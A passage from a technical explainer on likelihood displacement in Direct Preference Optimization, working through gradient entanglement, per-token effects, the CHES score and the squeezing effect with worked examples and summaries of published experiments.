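g_w·g_l = −|h|²/M and |g_w|² = |g_l|² = |h|²(M − 1)/M.

With ten tokens at probability 0.10 each, the inner product of the two gradients is −0.1|h|² and each gradient's squared length is 0.9|h|². The cosine is −0.11, so the angle between the gradients is slightly more than 90°. A DPO step raises log π(y_w) by C|h|² and lowers log π(y_l) by the same amount, so equal probability does not hinder learning in this example.

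The same reasoning extends to longer responses. In a model where only the last layer learns, the inner product of two token gradients has the inner product of their hidden embeddings as a factor. If the embeddings are perpendicular, the token gradients are too, whatever the tokens' probabilities. On the other hand, replacing a common word with a rare synonym can make a sentence a thousand times less likely but leave most of its token gradients nearly unchanged.

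### Training runs on summaries

In their larger experiments, Yuan and colleagues trained two open models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama-3 8B Instruct, on the TL;DR summaries. They made one pass through the data with β = 0.1 and 16 pairs per step. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of all the original weights.

In these runs, the log-probabilities of both responses fell under DPO, as expected if g_w·g_l is large and g_l is longer than g_w. The cosine between g_w and g_l was tracked during the runs, but pairs with high cosines were not compared to pairs with low ones. The runs therefore show that entanglement is common on a real dataset, but not that the most similar pairs caused the fall.

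Two features of the set-up limit the result further. The team skipped supervised fine-tuning on summaries, and no training step uses the held-out pairs. Any change in the held-out pairs' probabilities therefore comes from steps on other pairs, an effect that the equations for a single pair leave out.

A fall can also occur on the training pairs. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run that trained GPT-2 Medium on the same 100 preference pairs for 1,000 passes.

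| Pass through the data | Average log π(y_w) | Average log π(y_l) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The preferred responses lost 33.3 in the first 100 passes and another 27.8 in the next 900. Few developers would repeat a dataset this many times, but more than half of the fall came in the first tenth of the run. These figures are averages over pairs the model learned together, so even here the fall may not come from entanglement within each pair.

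### Interference between pairs

In practice, each training step combines the gradients of many pairs. Consider a preferred response with gradient g_w. Another pair in the batch, with gradients g′_w and g′_l and its own factor C′, changes that response's log-probability by approximately

C′ (g_w·g′_w − g_w·g′_l).

The sum of these terms over all the other pairs can be positive or negative. If g_w resembles the dispreferred responses in the batch's other pairs more than the preferred ones, those pairs lower its probability.

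Such interference can matter most for similar pairs, because their own signal is so weak. If 63 other pairs each lower log π(y_w) by 0.002C, they lower it by 0.126C in total. A pair with perpendicular gradients of length 1 contributes C, so its log π(y_w) still rises by 0.874C. But a pair whose gradients have length 1 and a cosine of 0.95 contributes only 0.05C, so its log π(y_w) falls by 0.076C, even though g_l is not longer than g_w.

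Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared a training step on one pair with a training step on a batch. They collected four responses to each of 64 prompts. GPT-4o wrote a preferred response, a contrasting dispreferred one, and an unrelated one that people then edited. They made the fourth by lightly rewording the preferred response.

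When Kim and colleagues took a separate step on each pair, the preferred response became more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. The reworded response also became more likely, although it was not in the training pair, and the unrelated response's probability hardly changed. When they took one step on all the pairs together, many preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this to "semantic spillover effects", meaning that training on one response also changes the probabilities of responses with related meanings.

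This experiment shows that steps which help each pair separately can harm many preferred responses when combined. It is weaker evidence about similarity within a pair, because GPT-4o wrote the two responses to contrast with each other. Step size may also have contributed to the result. The formula for the batch update adds the 64 gradients without dividing by 64, although the authors elsewhere describe averaging them. If they used the sum, the batch step could have been much longer than the individual steps, which would have made the first-order approximation less reliable. Repeating the batch step at a lower learning rate would separate the effect of step size from the effect of combining the pairs.

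Kim and colleagues' theorem predicts that a single-pair step at the start of DPO always raises the probability of y_w, but it covers only responses that do not share parameters. Their formula for the change in a response's log-probability includes that response's own gradient but omits its inner product with the other response's gradient. Real responses do share parameters, as the reworded response's gain shows.

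Interference may also explain why preferred responses of several words lost probability in Yuan and colleagues' sentiment experiment, even though the measured gradients implied a gain. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation was too loose. Steps on other pairs could also have lowered the probability of these responses, especially since every response in that dataset used almost the same words.

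The strength of interference depends on how closely the gradients from different prompts align. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which tries to stop models from refusing harmless requests, uses a related calculation to estimate how training on one prompt changes the answer to another. It applies the calculation only to the first token of the answer to keep it manageable. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) instead assumes that gradients from different prompts are nearly perpendicular, so that a batch of individually helpful pairs is also helpful as a whole. That assumption may be reasonable for prompts on unrelated subjects, but it is doubtful for a dataset of summaries or sentiment labels. Even tiny inner products can add up over a large batch if most have the same sign.

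## What happens at each token of two nearly identical responses

The response gradients g_w and g_l are sums of token gradients, so we can work out what a DPO step does to each token. Yuan and colleagues proved a theorem about responses that differ in one middle word, like the two sentences about the birthday message. It predicts that in the preferred response, the tokens before the differing word stay as probable as they were, the differing word becomes more probable, and the shared tokens after it become less probable. The last prediction depends on an assumption about the data and on how far training in one context carries over to another.

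The theorem uses a simplified language model with no layers, only an adjustable logit for each vocabulary token at each position, so training changes the logits directly. All changes below are for one small step and are given in multiples of C, the positive factor that contains the learning rate, β and the sigmoid weight.

### Before the difference

Both responses open with "It has a", so the gradients of those tokens cancel exactly in g_w − g_l. This also holds for real language models, as long as training does not add random noise to the two computations.

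The probability of the shared opening can change even when its gradients cancel. In a real model, the update that favors "positive" over "negative" changes weights that also produce the earlier predictions. The toy model doesn't have this effect because each position has its own logits.

Yuan and colleagues examine this in a second model, where only the last layer learns and the responses differ only in their final token. If h is the hidden embedding before that token and the two final tokens are equally likely, the changes are

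Δ log π(y_w) ≈ C(A + |h|²),

Δ log π(y_l) ≈ C(A − |h|²),

where A is the combined effect on all the earlier, shared tokens. A shared opening thus moves both log-probabilities by the same amount. If A is below −|h|², both responses become less likely, and if it is above |h|², both become more likely. Yuan and colleagues point out that A is more likely to reach this size when the opening is long.

The softmax formula suggests that the opening usually has to be very long to reverse the gain. Suppose that at some earlier position the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.002 and "negative" 0.001, and that the inner product of that position's embedding with h is half of |h|². The token at that position then adds only −0.0005|h|² to A, so it would take 2,000 such tokens to reverse the gain. The effect can be much larger if the opening contains one of the two differing words, because the step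 moves that word's own logit.

### At the difference

At the position where the two responses differ, the preceding text is the same but the next token is different. Let p_w be the probability of "positive" there and p_l the probability of "negative". For both responses, the gradient with respect to the logits subtracts the same token probabilities, so they cancel in g_w − g_l. The step raises the logit of "positive" by C, lowers the logit of "negative" by C, and leaves all other logits unchanged.

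The higher logit for "positive" adds C(1 − p_w) to log p_w, and the lower logit for "negative" adds C·p_l. Together they give

Δ log p_w ≈ C(1 − p_w + p_l).

This can't be negative, because p_w is at most 1. Yuan and colleagues reverse the signs of the two probabilities in the statement of their theorem, printing 1 + p_w − p_l, although their proof in the appendix arrives at the formula above. The printed expression is the size of the fall in log p_l. Neither expression can be negative, so their conclusion that the preferred word gains still holds, but the theorem as printed gives the wrong size for the gain. With p_w = 0.8 and p_l = 0.1, the correct gain is 0.3C and the printed one is 1.7C.

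The correct formula also implies that the gain shrinks as the model learns the distinction. The gain is C when the two words are equally likely and approaches zero as p_w approaches 1.

### After the difference

From "sentiment" onwards, the responses contain the same tokens, but they follow "positive" in one response and "negative" in the other. A shared token has probability a in the preferred response and b in the dispreferred response. The preferred response pushes the token's logit up by 1 − a, and the dispreferred response pushes it down by 1 − b. The toy model adds these changes, for a net change of b − a. If the token is more likely after the preferred word, b − a is negative and the token's logit falls.

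Yuan and colleagues assume that the shared tokens are indeed likelier after the preferred word, an assumption they take from Pal and colleagues. More exactly, they assume that at every later position the shared token is at least as probable in the preferred response as in the dispreferred one, and that every other token in the vocabulary is at most as probable. The theorem then gives the change for each shared token in the preferred response:

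Δ log a ≈ C[(1 − a)(b − a) − Σ s_w(j)(s_l(j) − s_w(j))].

The sum runs over all other tokens j, and s_w(j) and s_l(j) are their probabilities in the preferred and dispreferred contexts. Under the assumption, neither part of the expression can be positive, so no shared token gains probability.

A vocabulary of two tokens makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose a shared token has probability 0.9 after the preferred word and 0.7 after the dispreferred one, so the other token has probability 0.1 and 0.3. The change in log a is

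0.1 × (0.7 − 0.9) − 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.1) = −0.04.

The same token loses 0.12 in the dispreferred response, so the margin still grows by 0.08. The table adds these changes to those of two differing words that start out equally likely, and it treats every later token alike.

| Shared tokens after the difference | Δ log π(y_w) | Δ log π(y_l) | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0C | −1.0C | +2.0C |
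| 10 | +0.6C | −2.2C | +2.8C |
| 25 | 0 | −4.0C | +4.0C |
| 50 | −1.0C | −7.0C | +6.0C |

After 25 shared tokens, the losses cancel the whole gain at the differing word. The margin grows faster with every additional shared token, so a developer who watches only the margin would think the longest continuation is best. As training proceeds, fewer shared tokens are enough to outweigh the gain. Once the preferred word's probability has reached 0.8 and the dispreferred word's has dropped to 0.1, the gain is only 0.3C, and the losses at eight shared tokens exceed it.

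How predictable the tokens are matters even more than how many there are. With two tokens in the vocabulary, the theorem's formula reduces to 2C(1 − a)(b − a). A closing bracket with a = 0.99 and b = 0.98 loses only 0.0002C, so a gain of 1C would offset the losses from 5,000 such brackets. A word with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 loses 0.3C, so four such words outweigh the same gain. The damage therefore comes mainly from tokens that the model is unsure of and whose probability depends on the word that changed.

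The direction reverses if the shared token is more likely after the dispreferred word. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.9, each shared token gains 0.12C in the preferred response and 0.04C in the dispreferred one, so the continuation adds to the gain at the differing word instead of offsetting it.

Which case applies probably depends on how people made the pair. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) make small changes to a correct structured record, such as replacing a label with one the model often confuses with it. The text after the changed label was written to follow the correct label, so the assumption is more likely to hold. The opposite may be true if an editor corrects one mistake in a model's own answer and keeps the rest, because the model wrote the later text after making the mistake.

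The condition on the other tokens in the vocabulary matters too. Suppose three tokens, the first of which is the shared token, have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 after the preferred word, and 0.45, 0 and 0.55 after the dispreferred one. The shared token is more likely after the preferred word, yet the formula gives it a gain of 0.225C, because the step lowers the second token's logit so much that the first becomes more likely. The shared token's probabilities alone are therefore not always enough to predict whether it gains or loses.

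### How far an update carries over

The toy model gives the two contexts different probabilities after the responses differ, but applies every update to both. This makes sense if each logit has an adjustable part that the contexts share and a fixed part that differs between them. If each context had separate logits, only the upward push would reach the preferred response, and each shared token in the example would gain 0.02C.

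Real models are likely to fall between these extremes. Let κ be the fraction of an update in one context that carries over to the other. With two tokens in the vocabulary, the change becomes

Δ log a ≈ 2C(1 − a)[(1 − a) − κ(1 − b)].

| Fraction carried over (κ) | Change per shared token at a = 0.9, b = 0.7 | Tokens that use up a gain of 1C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.02C | None |
| 1/3 | 0 | None |
| 0.5 | −0.01C | 100 |
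| 1 | −0.04C | 25 |

The shared token loses probability only if κ exceeds (1 − a)/(1 − b), which is one third here. The previous section gave the same condition for a whole response, whose probability falls only if the cosine between the gradients exceeds the ratio of their lengths. If training updates only the last layer and the two hidden embeddings have equal length, κ is the cosine between those embeddings.

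Changing one word in a long text may barely change the later embeddings, which makes κ large. But the predictions then probably barely change either, which makes a − b small. The largest losses require two contexts that the model represents similarly but continues differently. This calculation leaves out effects between tokens at different positions, which occur in a real model.

### The sentiment experiment

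The birthday pair comes from a 2024 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who tested these predictions on GPT-2 small using a public dataset of tweets labelled positive or negative. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on four versions of the dataset that differed only in the wording around the label.

| Format | Preferred response for a positive statement | Log-probability of the preferred response |
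|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive | Rose |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment | Fell |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement | Fell further |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement | Did not rise |

In the single-token version, the dispreferred response lost probability, as intended in DPO. In the two versions with a suffix, both the preferred and dispreferred responses lost probability. The cosine between g_w and g_l soon became negative in the single-token version and stayed negative. It was positive in both suffix versions, and higher in the one with the longer suffix.

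The researchers also compared the gradients of individual tokens in one pair of responses with a prefix and a suffix. The gradients of the contrasting words, "positive" and "negative", had a cosine similarity below zero. Where the responses had the same word, the cosine similarity was much higher and sometimes close to 1. The researchers concluded that identical words cause gradient entanglement and contrasting words protect against it.

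The second half of that conclusion is too broad. Tokens before the difference have identical gradients in both responses, so their cosine is 1, but these gradients cancel and contribute nothing to the update. A high cosine can do harm only after the difference, and only if the dispreferred token's gradient is larger than the preferred token's.

The experiment supports the predicted pattern better than the explanation, because the measured gradients in both suffix versions implied that probability would rise, not fall. The suffix was also the same in every example, so if the model had learned it during fine-tuning, it would have been nearly certain of the suffix after either label, and the theorem would predict only tiny losses. Log-probabilities for each token would show whether the suffix lost probability, but the published curves are for whole responses.

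### Measurements on larger models

Later work has studied individual tokens in models with at least 7 billion parameters, mostly using ordinary preference pairs rather than pairs that differ by one word. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct measurement, made on about 209,000 preference pairs with a supervised fine-tuned Olmo 3 model of 7 billion parameters. For each token of a dispreferred response, it computes the inner product of the token's gradient with a gradient for the preferred response. If the product is positive, lowering the token's probability also lowers the probability of the preferred response.

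Three dispreferred responses illustrate the results. Correctly copied drug names, the JSON structure and correct chemical formulas aligned with the preferred direction. Tokens that started an error were less aligned with that direction or conflicted with it. In one response, the model wrongly listed the gene ASS1 as a drug. The token "ASS" conflicted more than the "1" that completed the name, which fits the distinction between tokens where the responses diverge and tokens that follow. Whether the token "acid" aligned or conflicted depended on whether it was correct in that position.

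Interference was weak on average across the whole dataset. Dutulescu and colleagues convert each token's score into a weight, from 0.27 for the strongest possible alignment to 0.73 for the strongest conflict, with 0.5 as neutral. The average weight was 0.489, so either most tokens scored close to zero compared with the most extreme token in their response, or positive and negative scores largely cancelled out.

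These scores differ from the terms of g_w·g_l in several ways. To save computation, the team measured gradients in a small set of added weights, and only once, before DPO began. They also compared each token with the average preferred gradient of the dataset and kept the higher score. They then enlarged the gradients of preferred tokens that the model already predicted with confidence. DPO's own gradients for such tokens are small, so the scores may overstate how much routine wording interferes.

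Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of common words more directly in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. They computed g_w and g_l at several points during DPO training, first with all tokens and then without the terms for about 50 frequent ones, such as "the", commas and formatting marks. The model's input stayed the same. At every point, the average cosine between g_w and g_l was lower without those terms. Depending on the model's tokenizer, the frequent tokens made up 36–41% of the text in held-out responses but 47–52% of the overlap between the two responses in a pair.

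This supports the idea that shared words make the two gradients more alike. It does not show that the preferred response would gain probability without those words, because removing tokens also changes the norms of g_w and g_l. The overlap measure also counts a word as shared wherever it occurs in the two responses, even if the surrounding text has nothing in common.

The 25-token example spreads the loss evenly, but measurements on real responses suggest that it is concentrated in fewer tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes several models at the token level, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and attributes a significant part of likelihood displacement to outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. *ConfPO* (2025) similarly reports that a few tokens had much longer gradients than the rest in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model, although the sample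 was only ten sentences. Both findings are compatible with the theorem's formula, in which the word with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 loses 1,500 times as much as the closing bracket. Neither paper separates the tokens before a difference from those after it.

Where the two responses differ may also matter. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) finds that the next-token predictions of a DPO-trained model differ most from those of its reference model at the beginning of a response, and much less later. This could be because ordinary pairs often diverge within the first few words, so a pair with a long shared opening might behave differently.

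Fodeh and colleagues studied nearly identical pairs in models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The responses are structured records in which a few tokens carry the labels and the rest are mostly brackets, field names and other fixed text. They found that a visible share of the gradient in DPO and its variants came from this fixed text. They sorted tokens by function, not position, so we can't tell how much of that gradient came from text after the first difference.

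In their tests, training on such pairs did not always reduce accuracy. On a dataset of clinical communication, they compared fine-tuned models before and after ordinary DPO, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and false labels. For the broadest category of labels, DPO lowered the score in four of six models. The changes ranged from a loss of 5.1 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to a gain of 3.4 points for a 14-billion-parameter one.

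## Similarity inside the model, and where the probability goes

The simplified models in the previous section predict that a preferred response of one token gains probability, and GPT-2 small behaved that way in the sentiment experiment. But when Razin and colleagues ran DPO on larger models, using a single prompt with one-token responses, the probability of the preferred token fell by 0.21 to 0.96. They attribute the drop to changes in the hidden embedding during training, which the simplified models leave out or hold fixed. Their analysis also helps predict which other responses gain the lost probability.

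### A hidden embedding that can move

A language model stores an output vector W_v for each token v in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it computes each token's logit as the inner product W_v·h, where h is the hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues analyze a model in which training adjusts both the output vectors and h directly. This is a simplification, because in a real network h depends on the weights of all the earlier layers.

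Let W̄ be the average of all output vectors, each weighted by its token's current probability. The direction of h that most raises the log-probability of token v is W_v − W̄. Since W̄ is the same for the preferred and the dispreferred token, it cancels in g_w − g_l, and a DPO step moves the hidden embedding by

Δh = C(W_w − W_l).

The same step adds C·h to the preferred token's output vector and subtracts C·h from the dispreferred token's. Together, these changes alter the log-probability of the preferred token by approximately

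Δ log p_w ≈ C[(W_w − W̄)·(W_w − W_l) + (1 − p_w + p_l)|h|²].

The second term comes from the output layer and is never negative. Apart from the factor |h|², it is the gain derived in the previous section for the differing word. The first term comes from the movement of h and can be negative.

### No, Never and Yes

A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose h is a single number, and the output values are 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". The model currently gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. (The output values alone could not make "No" the likeliest, because it lies between the other two, so we also assume a fixed bias on each logit.)

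The average output value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.9. If the annotator prefers "No" to "Never", W_w − W_l is −1 and the step lowers h. This lowers the logit of "Never" twice as much as the logit of "No", so the margin grows. It also raises the logit of "Yes", because its output value is negative. The table gives the resulting changes in log-probability as multiples of C.

| Token | Output value | Probability | Change from moving h | Change from the output layer | Total if h = 0.5 |
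|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | +0.3h² | −0.025 |
| Never (dispreferred) | 2 | 0.1 | −1.1 | −1.7h² | −1.525 |
| Yes | −1 | 0.1 | +1.9 | −0.7h² | +1.725 |

"Yes" gains the most, although it contradicts the preferred answer and appears in neither response. "No" loses probability when the size of h is below about 0.58, because the effect of the change in h then outweighs the gain from the output layer. At h = 1, "No" gains 0.2C, but "Yes" gains 1.2C.

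Preferring "No" to "Yes" works much better. W_w − W_l is then +2, and the movement of h changes the log-probabilities by +0.2C for "No", +2.2C for "Never" and −3.8C for "Yes". The largest gain again goes to a token outside the pair, but "Never" is similar in meaning to the preferred answer.

Razin and colleagues' first theorem attributes the harmful part of the update to two causes. The first is the inner product of the two output vectors, W_w·W_l, which is 2 for "No" and "Never". Weighted by 1 − p_w + p_l, or 0.3, it removes 0.6C from the preferred token's gain, which exactly cancels the contribution from the squared lengths of the two output vectors. The second is that other likely tokens may lie in the direction W_w − W_l. "Yes" does, which removes a further 0.1C.

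The first cause only partly fits the intuition that similar responses are harmful. If "Never" also had the output value 1, W_w − W_l would be zero and h would not move. The damage in the example arises because "Never" lies in the same direction as "No" but further out. The gradients with respect to h are g_w = 0.1 and g_l = 1.1, so they point the same way and g_l is eleven times as long. This meets the condition for a fall that we derived earlier for any pair of responses. The gradient for "No" is short because "No" already has most of the probability, which puts the average output value close to its own.

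### Training on a single prompt

Razin and colleagues tested these predictions on Persona, a dataset of statements that the model must agree or disagree with in one token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens for one pass through the data, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

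| Model | Preferred / dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Gaining tokens with a similar meaning | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of Yes | – |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No after a space | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of Yes | – |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of No | Yes, Yeah |
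| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The "other spellings" are separate tokens in the vocabulary, such as "yes" in lower case or "Yes" with a space in front. Shifting probability to one of them does little harm.

The results support the prediction about where the probability goes. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the tokens that gained notable probability were variants of the preferred answer. When the two had similar meanings, some of the probability went to the opposite answer, as in the example with "Yes".

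The table does not support the idea that similar meanings cause larger falls. The preferred token's probability fell by 0.62 on average in the three "Yes / No" rows and by 0.55 in the other three, and the largest fall occurred when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No". This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns output vectors rather than meanings. "Yes" and "No" are opposites, but they appear in the same places in a text, so their output vectors may be similar.

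These experiments also show that likelihood displacement can occur without several causes researchers had proposed: models that are too small, interference among many training examples, long responses, and the preceding fine-tuning. It occurred in a model with 8 billion parameters trained on one prompt with one-token responses, and Razin and colleagues report similar results without the fine-tuning. They also saw it with IPO, another loss that depends on the margin.

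Training normally uses many prompts, however, so interference between pairs matters too. Suppose prompt A has the pair "No" and "Never", prompt B has the pair "Yes" and "Sure", and on prompt A the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.10 and "Sure" 0.01. According to another of the theorems, training on B then pushes down the log-probability of "No" on A, even though the two pairs don't contradict each other. The push is proportional to 0.10 − 0.01 and to the inner product of the two prompts' embeddings. On one subset of Persona, Razin and colleagues found that all the inner products between prompt embeddings were positive in the three models.

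### Why the two theories disagree about single tokens

In their proof for one-token pairs, Yuan and colleagues train only the output layer. This removes the first term of the update and leaves (1 − p_w + p_l)|h|², so the preferred token never loses probability. Razin and colleagues prove the same result under the same restriction, so the two papers do not conflict. The falls in probability occur when the rest of the network is also trained.

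The gain that Yuan and colleagues observed in GPT-2 small is compatible with both theories, because a moving embedding can lead to a fall but doesn't have to. In the example, a larger h turns the loss into a gain. We cannot use the formula to predict which case applies to a real model, because it assumes that h and the output vectors learn at the same rate. In a network, how fast h changes depends on how all the earlier weights affect it.

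### The CHES score

In longer responses, the model computes a new hidden embedding before every token. Razin and colleagues treat the embedding of each distinct prefix as a separate parameter, so the two responses share embeddings only up to the point where they diverge. But they share the output vectors at every position, so a training step on one token affects all the others. The size of that effect depends on the inner product of the hidden embeddings at the two positions.

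Their third theorem adds up these effects. For every position in the preferred response and every position in the dispreferred one, the change in log π(y_w) contains

−α⁻ · (hidden embedding in y_w) · (hidden embedding in y_l).

The expression contains a corresponding term with a plus sign and a coefficient α⁺ for each pair of positions within the preferred response. Each coefficient is the inner product of the two positions' gradients with respect to the logits, and lies between −2 and 2. These gradients depend on the model's token probabilities.

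When Razin and colleagues calculated the coefficients for three models and two preference datasets, most were positive. They therefore set all of them, α⁻ and α⁺ alike, to one. They also left out the terms for the output vectors. What remains, with its sign reversed, is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

CHES = H_w·H_l − |H_w|².

H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and H_l is the same sum for the dispreferred response. A higher CHES score should mean a larger fall in log π(y_w). The formula has the same form as the exact condition for a single training step, under which y_w loses probability if g_w·g_l exceeds |g_w|². The CHES score replaces the two gradients with sums of embeddings, which take much less compute because they require only one forward pass per response.

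This replacement discards information that matters for very similar pairs. If both responses are single tokens, H_w and H_l are both the embedding of the prompt, so the score is zero for every such pair. The score cannot distinguish "No / Never" from "Yes / No" because the difference between these pairs lies in the output vectors.

Setting both coefficients to one also discards the model's confidence. The shared token from the previous section had probability 0.9 after the preferred word and 0.7 after the dispreferred one, in a vocabulary of two tokens. This gives α⁺ = 0.02 and α⁻ = 0.06. If the two embeddings are equal and have length 1, the token loses 0.04C. With both coefficients set to one, the two terms cancel and the predicted loss is zero. The score therefore does not capture the mechanism that lowers the probability of shared words after a one-word difference.

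Razin and colleagues describe a higher score as greater similarity, but two identical responses score exactly zero. The score is positive only when H_l extends further than H_w in the direction of H_w. A large positive score therefore indicates that the two responses are related, rather than nearly identical, and that the dispreferred one has the larger sum.

### The test on ordinary preference data

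Despite these omissions, the score predicted displacement well on ordinary data. Razin and colleagues calculated it for every pair in two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, using OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. For each model and dataset, they selected five groups of 512 pairs, around the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the score. They ran DPO separately on each group and measured how the average log-probability of that group's preferred responses changed.

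On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement in all three models. Preferred responses gained log-probability in the low-scoring groups and lost a great deal in the high-scoring ones. The two rankings of five groups would match by chance only once in 120 attempts, so a match in all three models is strong evidence of a real relation. The team reports similar findings on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

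They repeated the procedure with edit distance, adjusted for response length, which Pal and colleagues had connected with displacement. They also repeated it with the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither measure predicted displacement. In almost every group, including those with the most similar pairs, the preferred responses gained log-probability, and the few decreases were small.

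This result limits Pal and colleagues' claim but does not refute it. They showed the effect of a small edit distance in controlled settings, where the responses differ in a few places by design. The 512 pairs with the smallest edit distance in a general dataset may still differ in many words. The test therefore shows that edit distance is a poor way to find harmful pairs in a dataset like UltraFeedback, but not that training on pairs that differ by one word is safe.

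### The effect of response length

The CHES score depends strongly on the lengths of the responses. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings from the two responses were positive, so each additional token in the dispreferred response tends to raise the score. In the extreme case where every embedding is the same unit vector, the score is n_w(n_l − n_w), where n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and dispreferred responses. Length alone would then give a score of +2,500 to a pair with a 50-token preferred response and a 100-token dispreferred one, and −5,000 if the lengths were reversed.

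Razin and colleagues observed this pattern in their data, where the dispreferred response was often longer in pairs with high scores and the preferred response was often longer in pairs with low scores. They therefore also define a length-normalized CHES score, which uses the average embedding of each response instead of the sum. This score would be zero for both pairs in the example above. They used this version to filter a dataset for training models to refuse harmful requests, so that the filter would not select pairs by length.

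But the percentile test used the unnormalized score, and its main comparison has no group of pairs ranked by the difference in length alone, so length could explain some of the score's success. That would weaken the evidence that similarity in the model's representations is the cause. It would not make the prediction spurious, because a longer dispreferred response contributes more token gradients and often has a longer g_l, which is one of the conditions for a fall. Repeating the test on pairs whose responses are equally long could separate the effect of length from that of similarity.

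### The squeezing effect

The theory is less definite about which responses gain probability when the responses are long. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for the change in any third response's probability, but they found it hard to tell in general which signs its coefficients will have. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) argue for a simpler answer, which they call the squeezing effect: DPO concentrates probability on whatever was already most likely under the model.

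The effect comes from the softmax. Lowering the log-probability of one token lowers that token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to the token's current probability. The likeliest token therefore receives the largest boost, and after the softmax it can take probability from all the rest. If h is fixed and has length 1, the log-probability of any token v other than the dispreferred one changes by

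C(p_v + p_l − S),

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens. When one token dominates, S is large, and only that token exceeds it. The third column of the table shows what happens when training pushes down a dispreferred token with a probability of 0.01 and does nothing else.

| Token | Probability | Change if training only pushes D down | Change if training also pushes B up |
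|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.17C | −0.19C |
| B (preferred) | 0.20 | −0.33C | +0.81C |
| C | 0.09 | −0.44C | −0.19C |
| D (dispreferred) | 0.01 | −1.52C | −1.19C |

Token A gains probability, while B and C lose much more than D had. The effect is weaker if the dispreferred token is likely. For example, if D had a probability of 0.40 and the others had 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, S would be 0.30 and all three would gain. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why DPO often works better with on-policy responses, which the model has just generated. Such responses are usually fairly likely under the model, but responses written by people or other models may not be.

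DPO also pushes the preferred response up, which changes the result substantially, as the last column shows. With both pushes, the boosts to the other logits cancel, B gains and the dominant token A loses. Razin and colleagues object that DPO can never lower the preferred token's probability in the setting for which Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect, with one-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding. The effect therefore cannot fully explain likelihood displacement. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the fixed embeddings and models the push on the dispreferred response as a separate update with a negative learning rate. This model can reproduce squeezing, but it doesn't explain why the push on the preferred response fails to prevent it.

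One possible reason is that the two pushes act in different places. Once two long responses have diverged, each token of the dispreferred response follows text that does not occur in the preferred one. At those positions no upward push exactly matches the downward one, so squeezing can occur there and spread to other contexts through shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated when both pushes act and when text is generated token by token. The objection does not apply to methods that only push responses down. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the idea more widely and notes that negative gradients also occur in machine unlearning, where developers try to remove something a model has learned.

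### What gained probability in longer responses

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and in two small Qwen1.5 models. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. To see how the effect spreads, they also measured the probability of other responses to 500 of the prompts, such as ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred and dispreferred responses.

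During DPO, the preferred response, the dispreferred response and the rephrased versions of each all became less likely. The probability of the preferred response fell more slowly than that of its rephrased versions, and the probability of the dispreferred response fell faster than that of its rephrased versions. Rephrased versions of the preferred response also lost probability more slowly than those of the dispreferred one, although none of the rephrased versions was in the training data. This fits the view that DPO's upward push on the preferred response and downward push on the dispreferred one also affect similar responses, but it doesn't explain why all the probabilities fell.

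To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland recorded the probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each preferred response. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. By comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses from −130 to −90.

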